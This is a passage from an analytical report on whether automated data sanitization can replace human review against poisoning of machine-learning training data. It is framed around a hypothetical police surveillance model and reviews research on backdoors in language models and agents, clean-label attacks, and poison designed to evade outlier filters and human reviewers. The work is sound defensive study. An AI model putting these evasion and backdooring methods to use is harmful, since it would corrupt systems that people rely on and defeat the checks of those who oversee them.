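# Whether automated data sanitization can replace human review against data poisoning

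## How poisoned data reach a system that retrains itself

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's behaviour by inserting or altering examples in its training data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, says that a poisoner, unlike an ordinary hacker, doesn't have to break into a protected system and can instead leave material where a future system will probably pick it up. Developers have two main defences. Data sanitization means finding and removing suspect examples before a model trains on them. In human review, people inspect the training data, investigate anomalies and approve new versions of the model.

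Suppose a government polices its population with an AI that retrains itself on new data, which no engineer checks. The people it targets might be able to sabotage the AI by corrupting that data. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, stall or leak, and replacing them with machines removes that restraint. The engineers who vet the machines' data are among the last staff such a regime would still need. If it dismissed them too, it might exchange the risk of disloyal employees for the risk of corrupted data.

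Researchers have studied poisoning mostly in image classifiers and language models and rarely in police systems, so applying their results to a police system always requires inference.

### The retraining loop

A hypothetical interior ministry runs a model that flags suspected protest organisers from social media posts, street-camera footage and informants' reports. Each month the ministry's software repeats a cycle called a retraining loop: it gathers new material, labels and filters it, trains a new version of the model, tests that version and releases it in place of the old one. The new version's flags affect whom the police watch, and so what the software gathers next.

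Outsiders have the most access to the data during collection. The ministry cannot prevent this, because the suspects themselves supply the raw material. They write the posts and walk past the cameras, some talk to informants, and a few may be informants themselves. A reviewer at this stage would ask where a batch came from and why, for example, one district had suddenly sent in five times its usual number of reports.

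Outsiders' content does end up in the collections from which developers train. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language-model developers use. The audit turned up material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has flooded the internet with propaganda. Text in the archive still has some way to go before it is in a training set, though, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of it would get there if an attacker planted it in public comment sections. They multiplied three probabilities:

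P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Here 0.034 is the share of crawled pages that carry comments, 0.719 is the share of planted comments that survive the conversion of a web page into plain text, and 0.055 is the share of the resulting pages that pass automated filters for spam, language and quality. Graf and colleagues simulated the planting and posted nothing on live sites. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference they did not consider significant. The filters removed about nineteen in twenty of the poisoned pages, but the poison had little to do with it. They also estimated that text planted in automated advertisements has almost no chance of getting through, because the conversion to plain text leaves out the advertisements' content.

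Poisoned data would probably reach a police system more easily than a web archive. A police system collects suspects' posts on purpose, so the 3.4% at the start of the calculation would be much closer to 100%.

Labelling gives each example the answer the model should learn, here "organiser" or "bystander". The labels might come from informants, arrest records, hired annotators or the previous version of the model. An outsider can file false reports, or take a job with the labelling contractor, which Hershkovitz lists among the major routes of attack. The reviewer's task is to check a sample of the labels against the posts and pictures.

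Filtering programs then drop duplicates, spam, damaged files and anything that resembles known poison. Outsiders cannot alter the filter, but they can design their submissions to pass it. Hershkovitz adds that routine cleaning can remove the small irregularities that would otherwise have revealed the tampering. A reviewer at this stage would read the borderline cases and some of what the filter let through.

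During training, an outsider has no access to the system and can influence it only through examples already in the training data. An engineer might notice an unusual training run, but poison that makes up a tiny part of the data causes few visible signs.

A poisoned version of the system can pass testing because standard tests measure performance on ordinary inputs. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text that contained a small amount of poison. Their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. If the ministry still employs a human tester, that person could try inputs that the benchmarks leave out.

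The last check comes before release, when either a person approves the new version or a program compares its scores with a threshold. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, one of Hershkovitz's cases, is an early example of what happens without this check. In 2016, users quickly changed its behaviour just by talking to it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer parallel to the ministry's model, a safety classifier that retrains automatically on outsiders' attempts to evade it. Poisoning 1% of the training data made the classifier block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request and miss up to 96% of harmful requests.

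### Kinds of poison

A label-flipping attack mislabels examples without changing their content. In the ministry's case, an informant might repeatedly report a known organiser as a bystander. A clean-label attack slightly alters an example's content but keeps its correct label. For example, photographs of an organiser might carry the right name but contain changes too faint to see, so the model learns a distorted version of the face. A reviewer who compares labels with content has a fair chance of catching flipped labels but will find nothing wrong with clean-label examples.

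A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The term describes the poison's effect on the model, which an attacker can produce with flipped labels, clean labels or wholly invented examples. A backdoored version of the ministry's model would work normally on everyone except people whose posts or pictures carried the trigger.

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they want to spoil. Some try to degrade all of it, so that the police stop trusting its output. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how that kind of damage grows. They trained language models with a controlled share ε of corrupted text and compared them with clean twins by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not met before. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly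 followed a power law:

Δ(ε) = (poisoned perplexity ÷ clean perplexity) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the runs. Halder and colleagues proved that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, a should generally equal 2, so that half the poison does a quarter of the damage. In their runs, a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length, and they spend much of the paper trying to explain why. In either case, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the more surveillance data the ministry collects, the more poison a saboteur needs to do the same general harm. That harm also appears in the scores that an automatic test checks.

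Attacks on selected cases are harder to detect because they change the model's output for certain people or inputs and leave its overall accuracy intact. Hershkovitz gives a hypothetical example close to policing, in which a system for detecting online radicalisation works normally on the general population but keeps marking posts from one ethnic or religious minority as high-risk. The victims in this example are bystanders. A rival official or a foreign service could use the method as easily as dissidents could, perhaps more easily, because it takes some organisation.

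### Measuring the errors

Researchers judge an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. They judge a data filter by its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags as poisoned, and its false negative rate, the share of poisoned examples it passes as clean.

Even low false positive and false negative rates can cause problems. Suppose the ministry collects a million items in a month, 250 of them poisoned, and its filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. The filter catches 225 of the 250 poisoned items but also flags about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in 45 is correct. Reviewers could check the flagged items. Without reviewers, the ministry can either delete everything flagged and lose 1% of its clean data, quite possibly the unusual cases the model would have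 learned most from, or loosen the filter and let more poisoned items in.

The rates also hold only for the kind of poison used to measure them. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs poison to pass it, so a filter that does well against last year's poison may do badly against this attacker. Graf and colleagues assumed a partly adaptive attacker, who can run publicly released filtering tools on the material before posting it. The ministry could keep its own filters secret, which would help while they stayed secret. A cruder way to get past a good filter is to submit more poison. If the false negative rate is 10%, an attacker who submits 2,500 poisoned items still gets about 250 through.

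### How many poisoned examples it takes

Whether 250 is a lot depends on whether the amount of poison an attacker needs grows with the dataset. Earlier studies of language models mostly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. This was reassuring, because even a small percentage of an enormous dataset is a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in what were then the largest experiments of their kind.

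They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each combination and repeated every setup with three random seeds, which produced 72 models in total.

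The crude backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the input and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the perplexity of the output rose by more than 50 after the phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

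The pattern also holds for backdoors that do something other than produce gibberish. In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on rather than their share. They found the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. This may be the result that matters most to the ministry, whose monthly update would resemble fine-tuning more than training from scratch. The rule has exceptions. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026),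 the success of a different kind of attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

Backdoors can also fade with further training on clean data. Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly from close to 100%. The rate of decline differed among the three methods they had used to mix in the poison, but they did not try to explain the difference from only three cases. They ran this test on the language-switching backdoor, not on the 72 gibberish models. In a fine-tuned Llama model, training on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor.

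Deliberate correction worked faster. About 100 examples of the right behaviour brought the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But those examples were German questions with English answers, chosen to counter the specific behaviour the poison had planted. A defender who does not know what the poison does cannot prepare such examples.

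Souly and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. Gibberish is easy to teach, and they leave open whether subtler behaviour needs more poison. They did not test whether a backdoor survives all the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was also far smaller than today's best models.

Hu and colleagues later planted a backdoor that made an AI agent, a model that operates a computer, run a harmful command. They then gave their models a full course of further training on clean data. The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the original text, or roughly half a million documents, was poisoned. Its most effective version succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked. A weaker type of trigger reached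 10.5% in the largest model with the same amount of poisoned text. They also tested 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had compromised every one of Souly's models on an easier task. The attack then worked on only 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single training run.

Poisoning is sometimes less durable in larger models. Graf and colleagues used poison to bias models towards one company over its competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while the one with 709 million kept under 15%. It is therefore unknown how many poisoned examples would corrupt a classifier of protest organisers, and the number could be well above 250. Even so, the ministry could not rely on the volume of its surveillance data to prevent a backdoor.

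## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Automated defences can replace human reviewers only if they catch at least what the reviewers catch, which may be less than people expect. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a widely cited survey, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) say that organisations are vulnerable to poisoning because they lack trustworthy human supervision. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, take this to imply that human inspection would prevent such attacks, a belief they describe as traditional, with people as the "final backstop". Goldblum and colleagues do not claim quite that much. They worry about developers who gather data from anonymous strangers and leave the curation to software or contractors. A supervisor could reduce that risk by turning away unknown suppliers, even without being able to recognise poisoned images.

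*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which proposes an automated defence, takes the opposite view, that people cannot detect the weaknesses poisoning creates even when they label and check the data. Deciding between these views requires trials in which people look for poison, and researchers have run only a few.

### A trial with 48 annotators

Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They drew 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and made 16 poisoned versions of the set, each with a different attack. Every version had 100 poisoned images in the same positions, so that the results would be comparable. Three annotators inspected each version, and nobody inspected more than one. They viewed each image with its label on a web page and decided whether the image was clean and matched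 the label.

The annotators did well when the label was wrong. They caught 91.67% of flipped labels, and when an attack changed both the label and the image, they missed 10.8% of the poison, averaged over ten attacks. But averaged over five attacks, they missed more than 86% of clean-label poison, in which the image is altered but the label is still correct. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90%.

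The annotators' success with flipped labels may not carry over to the ministry, because its labels are harder to check. A photograph seldom shows whether a person organises protests, and a reviewer who doubted an informant's report would need other evidence to correct it.

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. In a set of 1,000 images, that is about 82 false alarms, so if an annotator found 92 flipped labels, roughly half of their flags would have been correct. That share would be far lower in data with less poison.

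### Outlier scores on the same kind of picture

Zeng and colleagues also tested five automated methods on CIFAR-10. Each method gives every image an outlier score, an estimate of how unusual it is. The researchers kept the 100 least unusual images in each of the ten classes, measured what share of those in the attacked class were clean, and compared this with picking images at random.

Each of the five methods tested did worse than random picking against at least one of the four attacks. Against flipped labels, a random selection was 83.3% clean. The best method reached 93.3%, but the worst reached only 69.0%, so it selected more poisoned data than random picking did. Against one clean-label backdoor, a random selection was 90% clean, and the methods ranged from 94% to zero. The method that scored zero kept only poisoned images in the attacked class, presumably because the poison had distorted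 its standard for what was typical.

People beat the automated methods by a wide margin when the attack changed labels, but did worse than most of them on clean-label poison. The comparison is loose because the annotators had to judge every image and faced 16 attacks, while the programs faced four and only had to pick the images with the best scores. Zeng and colleagues were also promoting their own program. In their main tests, every image it picked was clean, but it picked only about 5% of a dataset at a time. That is enough for a reference set, a small set of examples vouched for as clean, but too little to train a good model on.

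If the ministry replaced its reviewers with simple outlier scores, it would probably become more vulnerable to false labels and perhaps slightly less vulnerable to clean-label poison. False labels are the easier attack for its opponents, because an informant needs no technical skill to file a false report.

### Sharper pictures, text and code

CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with other pictures. A newer trial suggests that sharper images don't always help. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 participants, briefed on what triggers usually look like, tried to pick the poisoned image from each group of five. They chose wrongly 80.8% of the time with low-resolution images, and 80.4% and 79.5% of the time with two high-resolution collections, about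 the same as the 80% expected from guessing. The participants had an advantage over real reviewers because they knew that every group contained exactly one poisoned image. However, the researchers had designed this attack to be invisible, and other attacks are easier to see.

The benchmark study *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that some attacks described as clean-label do not look clean to human inspectors. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) found the same problem with text. In its first task, seven students, all native English speakers, judged whether short film reviews were positive or negative. Their majority verdict matched the label for 92.9% of the clean reviews, but for only 69.2% and 17.7% of the reviews from two supposedly clean-label attacks, with about 20 reviews per attack. A reviewer who only checked labels would have caught much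 of this poison.

The students then looked for reviews that stood out, on pages that mixed ten poisoned reviews with ten clean ones. They missed 22% of the poisoned reviews when the attacker had inserted the same out-of-place phrase in each, and 36% when the attacker had rewritten them in biblical English. You and Lowd's own attack gave the reviews a single stylistic trait, and the students missed 45% to 76% of them, depending on which of the attack's five versions they saw. Two of those versions had attack success rates above 97%, and the students missed 64% of the reviews from each. Plain paraphrases were the hardest to spot, with 94% missed, but they worked in only 11% of attempts.

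You and Lowd found that the students' judgements agreed poorly with automated measures of text quality, which researchers often use to estimate how noticeable an attack is. The inserted phrase scored highest on one measure, although it was the poison that the students caught most often. A developer who relied on such a score instead of readers could overlook the crudest attack in the trial.

Results with computer code vary even more. In a trial in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three software engineers searched samples of 375 pieces of code for three kinds of poison, one kind per sample. They had at least four years' experience with the programming language and knew what data poisoning was, but not what form it would take. They found all of the poison that repeated one fixed snippet, 89% of the poison that varied the snippet by simple rules, and 4% of the poison that the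 attacker had adapted to each program. They spent 126 minutes on the adapted poison, compared with 44 on the fixed snippet, and about 97% of their flags were wrong. One engineer could not find any pattern and ended up flagging whatever code looked messy.

The survey *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a similar experiment by Sun and colleagues. Developers who tried to tell poisoned code from clean code achieved an F1 score of 0.43, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned code that people catch with the share of their flags that are correct.

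These trials are small, and there seem to be no similar ones with video, which the ministry would need for its street cameras. The trials probably also overstate how well reviewers would detect poisoned data at work. Participants were looking for poisoned samples, whose share of what they saw ranged from about 5% in the code trial to 50% in the text trial. An employee who might read thousands of ordinary posts before seeing a poisoned one would have more trouble staying alert.

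### China's mixture of people and software

In practice, developers use both people and software to check data. China's national standard for public generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, calls for both. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard's drafters included Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police.

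Under the standard, a company must examine a random sample from each source before collecting data from it, and another afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It must then filter all of its training data with methods such as keyword lists, classification models and manual spot checks.

An appendix suggests how to test whether the filtering worked. For each type of data, such as text or video, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% of these must pass. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

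The standard requires more human work on annotations, the labels and model answers that people or programs add to the data. One person annotates and a different person reviews. For annotations that teach a model ordinary tasks, people check a sample from every batch, and the company must redo any batch where they find inaccurate content. For annotations that make a model's answers safer, at least one auditor must approve every item. Companies therefore have to review every item in only a small, sensitive part of their data.

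All this has more to do with forbidden content than with sabotage. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and the disclosure of others' trade secrets, but not planted training examples. In an overview of this group of Chinese standards, CSET (2025) traces them to leaders' concern about AI output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and doubts how far companies will comply while rushing to release new models. The standard does require companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, but it lets them choose the detection method.

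Jiang Cheng, an annotator with ten years' experience, describes a similar division of labour in an interview for *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a *China Youth Daily* article. Jiang's team checks samples of openly available text by hand, then uses models to scan all of it. The text gets scores for grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy. Poisoned text could score well on all five, because a correctly labelled, inoffensive and factually accurate example can still carry a trigger.

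### The odds of sampling a poisoned document

A manual check of 4,000 items sounds thorough, but it would almost certainly miss the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues poisoned their largest model. That model trained on 260 billion tokens of text, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the whole collection held some 155 million documents. When reviewers draw n documents at random from a collection of N, of which k are poisoned, the chance that they draw at least one poisoned document is approximately:

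P(at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

If reviewers read a random sample of 4,000 documents from a dataset of 155 million that contains 250 poisoned ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is about 0.6%. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read about 1.8 million documents, more than 450 times as many as the standard suggests.

The software check covers far more. A 10% sample would contain 25 of the poisoned documents on average, and the chance that it would contain none is less than one in 200 billion. But the software also has to detect them, and they may contain nothing that a program built to find forbidden content would flag.

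Even if reviewers or software flagged every poisoned document in their samples, the collection could still pass. The rules allow up to 160 failures among the 4,000 items checked by hand and about 310,000 among the 15.5 million checked by software. Such limits make sense for offensive content, because slightly more or less of it makes only a small difference to the model, but they offer little protection against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

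The ministry's reviewers would have better odds, because its monthly collection is much smaller. If 250 of a million items are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the reviewers perform as well as Zeng's annotators, their chance of drawing a poisoned item and recognising it is about 60% for flipped labels, but no more than 13% for clean-label poison. They would also flag about 365 clean items in the same sample.

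### Reading everything or following a lead

Reading everything removes luck. This is infeasible for a web-sized collection: at five minutes per document, 155 million documents would take more than 6,000 years of full-time work. The ministry might be able to afford it. You and Lowd gave their students an hour and a half to look through 400 short reviews and paid them $18 an hour. At that speed and wage, a million short posts would take 3,750 hours, a month's work for about 23 people, and cost less than $70,000. Photographs, video and long reports would take longer.

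At the error rates in Zeng's trial, those 23 people would catch about 229 of 250 flipped labels, provided that none of them wanted the poison to get through. They would also flag about 91,000 clean items, which two or three colleagues could recheck within the month. If the poison were clean-label, they would catch fewer than 35 of the 250 items and miss more than 215, perhaps still enough for a backdoor. Reading every item would therefore give the ministry real protection against lying informants but little against a technically skilled opponent.

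An investigation starts from something suspicious, such as a strange output or a sudden rise in reports from one district, and works back to the data behind it. The inspection trials hardly measure how well people do this. Zeng's annotators saw only an image and a label, not who had supplied the image, when it had arrived or what else had come from the same source. A ministry employee could look up all of that, and might find reason to suspect an informant's photographs even if the images looked normal.

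The engineers in the code trial came closest to investigating. While skimming the samples with the fixed snippet, one of them noticed that the same error-handling statement had appeared three times, and used a search function to find every other copy. Searching did not work for the snippet that varied, so another engineer had to reread the code. Nobody identified a pattern to search for in the adapted poison.

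Reviewing even a small sample can help expose a poisoned source. Removing one poisoned item out of 250 does almost nothing to stop an attack, but a reviewer who recognises a false label can then remove every other report from the same informant. To pass this kind of review, an attacker would have to spread the poison over many sources with no visible connection, which takes more people or more fake accounts.

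Reviewers rarely notice clean-label poison when they inspect data, so the first sign of it would have to come from the model's behaviour. The Chinese standard provides one way to detect such signs, because it requires companies to accept complaints from the public and employ staff to analyse them. Complaints would help little with a police system, because people it wrongly flags may be afraid to contact the authorities, and an organiser it wrongly ignores has good reason to keep quiet.

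## Filtering out statistical outliers

Software can score every item in a dataset, including those that a reviewer's sample would miss. Most automated filters look for outliers, examples that differ from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that poisoned data that looked just like clean data would hardly change what a model learns, so an attacker has to make it different. A filter that drops whatever looks too different should therefore remove the poisoned data, even if nobody knows what the attack was.

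The difference may show up in how badly the model predicts an example's label, or in the model's features (the internal numbers it computes from each input), even when it isn't visible in the raw data.

### Distance, loss and clusters

The simplest filter averages all the examples that share a label and drops the ones farthest from the average. If an informant reported an organiser as a bystander, the organiser's posts might lie far from the average bystander's. A nearest-neighbour filter measures how far each example is from, say, its fifth-closest neighbour, and drops the most isolated examples.

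Loss filtering trains a model on all the data and drops the examples with the highest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts an example's label. The theory is that a false label contradicts what the model has learned from the true ones.

Activation clustering also starts by training a model on the whole dataset. It then groups the examples that share a label by their features, and treats a small group that separates from the rest as poison. This fails when the poisoned group is not small. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which a tenth of the images were poisoned and clustering flagged none of them. Poisoned images made up half of the attacked class, so there was probably no minority to find.

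### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a filter that looks for the direction in which poison stretches a class. It also begins with a model trained on all the data, poison included. For each label, the software then:

1. takes the features of every example with that label and subtracts their average, so that the class is centred on zero;
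2. finds the direction in which the centred features vary most;
3. scores each example by how far it lies along that direction, squared;
4. drops the examples with the highest scores.

In symbols, the score of an example x is:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x) is the example's list of features, R̄ is the class average and v is the direction of greatest variance. After cleaning every class, the software trains a new model from scratch.

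Suppose the class "bystander" has ten examples, two of them poisoned, and the model represents each example with two features. The class average is (2, 3).

| Examples | Features | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisoned | (6, 3) twice | (4, 0) twice | 16 |
| 2 clean | (0, 2), (0, 4) | (−2, −1), (−2, 1) | 4 |
| 4 clean | (1, 2) twice, (1, 4) twice | (−1, −1) twice, (−1, 1) twice | 1 |
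| 2 clean | (2, 2), (2, 4) | (0, −1), (0, 1) | 0 |

The first feature varies more than the second, and the two are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variance runs along the first feature. Each example's score is then the square of its first centred number. Tran and colleagues drop 1.5 times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned. Here that removes three examples, both poisoned ones and one of the two clean examples that scored 4. The defender has to guess how many examples are poisoned, and the method discards some clean data by design.

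The filter worked well on the attacks they tried. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small trigger, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, and in most runs the filter left only a handful or none. In the worst run they report, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived, but the retrained model put only 2% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class, compared with 1.2% for a model trained only on clean data. They also merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to test whether poison would be harder to detect in a more varied class, and the filter still removed every mislabelled car they had added.

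The filter did not work on raw pixels. A trigger very reliably predicts the attacker's label, so training amplifies it, and it stands out from the normal variation among images only after that. Spectral signatures therefore detect a backdoor only after it has been learned by a first model, which is then discarded.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate clean from poisoned examples if the two groups' averages are far enough apart:

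(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The guarantee requires a gap of about 11σ if 5% of a class is poisoned, and about 155σ if 250 items in a million are. The filter may work without the guarantee, but sparse poison is harder to find because a few examples add little to the variance of a large class, so the direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to them.

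Correctly labelled poison can defeat the method even when there is plenty of it. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the filter was given the class to search and flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. For most class pairs tested, it found none of the poisoned images, although picking 135 images at random would have found about 15. In the CIFAR-10 test where clustering failed, spectral scores were barely better than guessing, and the researchers could not explain why. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), that such filters work against many attacks with false labels and a fixed visible patch, but that older defences struggle when the trigger changes from image to image.

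### Poison designed to pass the filters

Many early attacks ignored defences, which made filters look better than they were. Koh and colleagues tested five filters. Two used distance from the class average, and the others used nearest neighbours, loss and a method related to the spectral one. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters. They then designed poison specifically to evade the filters, and the result changed how researchers judge defences.

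The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, which was enough to remove every poisoned example. Even so, on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, about 124 poisoned emails raised a simple spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%. On film reviews from the website IMDB, 750 poisoned reviews raised test error from 12% to 29%.

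The poisoned emails evaded detection partly because they resembled one another. A nearest-neighbour filter can flag a single strange email because it has no close neighbours, but it passes a group of near-copies because they are close to each other. Grouping also lowers the loss on these emails, because a model gains more by fitting a group than by fitting one stray example. Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison need not weaken it, since for two common types of simple classifier, copies of two distinct examples, one per class, can do whatever a more varied set could. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, because an attacker can make the copies differ slightly.

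Crowding poisoned examples together doesn't get them past a filter based on class averages, because 3% of the data can barely move an average. The researchers instead calculated which examples would do the most damage while staying within the filter's permitted distance from the average.

Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which the ministry's opponents probably would not. A disloyal official might know these things, but someone writing posts from outside would not. The classifiers were also much simpler than a modern language model. The attack raised overall error so sharply that any routine test before release should reveal it.

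Someone who opened a few of the emails might also have noticed nonsense that all five filters passed. The classifiers used a list of word counts for each email, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the poisoned lists might not match any grammatical sentence. They studied automated filters because they were interested in datasets too large for people to inspect.

### Newer filters

Later designs do much better against some attacks. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, protected a program that recognises spoken commands. The attacker laid a quiet clap over recordings of various words and relabelled them "left". Because the labels might be false, the researchers first trained a model on the sounds alone. They then sorted the recordings into 1,000 groups by similarity and discarded every recording whose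 label disagreed with the majority in its group. A second round of sorting made the filtering more precise.

Thebaud and colleagues' filter removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean data, and the attack success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. Activation clustering removed only 4% of the same poison. Spectral signatures removed 70% of it, along with 43% of the clean data, and the attack still worked almost every time. Thebaud and colleagues then varied the attack. Their filter removed more than 98% of the poison in nine of 11 versions and never more than 8% of the clean data.

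In one version, however, where the only change was a louder clap, it removed 0.02% of the poison. The researchers do not explain the failure, but the loud clap probably made the poisoned recordings sound so alike that they formed their own groups, in which most recordings had the false label. That would be the same crowding that Koh and colleagues exploited. A person who played a few of these recordings would have heard a loud clap over a word other than "left".

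Even a high removal rate can leave enough poison for an attack to succeed. When the trigger was a piece of music, the filter removed 98.6% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 21% of the time. Poisoned examples also differ in how much they contribute to an attack. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* found that only 8% of the poisoned images were responsible for the success of one attack on image classifiers trained from scratch, so a filter could remove nine-tenths of the poison and still miss the images that make the attack work.

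Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples all push it the same way, so they must have something in common. For captioned pictures, their filter looks for signs such as a phrase that recurs under pictures that don't look alike. Over 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data.

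The filter's weaknesses matter for a surveillance system. In a test with one of the attacks, it missed the poison at all four of the rates below 5% that the researchers tried. They also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the filter. One adapted attack cut the share of poison caught to 1%, but the changes nearly ruined the attack even without a filter. Another cut the share to 13% and still succeeded 16% of the time after filtering, compared with under 2% before the adaptation.

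Another way to deal with crowding is to judge each example by itself. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how training on a single example would change a language model, and flags the example if the change is spread over unusually many directions. The researchers argue that poisoned examples cause this spread because they have to teach both the normal task and the association between trigger and response. The filter caught all the poison in 16 main tests and in further tests where poison made up 1% to 90% of the data, but on one dataset more than 40% of its flags were wrong. All the attacks taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, which is an easy change to notice. The lowest share tested, 1%, is 40 times the share in the ministry's example of 250 items in a million.

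Loss filtering has done worse with language models, because poison is not always hard to learn. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions about chosen groups, such as men or supporters of a political party. In one test, 1% of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Dropping the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as dropping half at random would have. The researchers suggest that the poisoned answers were easy to learn because the model's developers had already trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

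In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poison was easier to learn than the clean data. On two of three datasets, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. A filter that dropped the examples with the lowest loss would have caught nearly all of the poison, but the defender would have had to know in advance to drop low-loss examples rather than high-loss ones. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 2% of the examples were poisoned, and most of the general text anomaly detectors tested found none of them.

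These results are consistent with the test by Zeng and colleagues, in which every outlier score did worse than random selection against at least one attack. An automated ministry could run several filters at once, so that an attacker would have to get past all of them. But each added filter would also discard more clean data, and the poisoned data made by Koh and colleagues got past five filters.

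### When poison looks like a natural pattern

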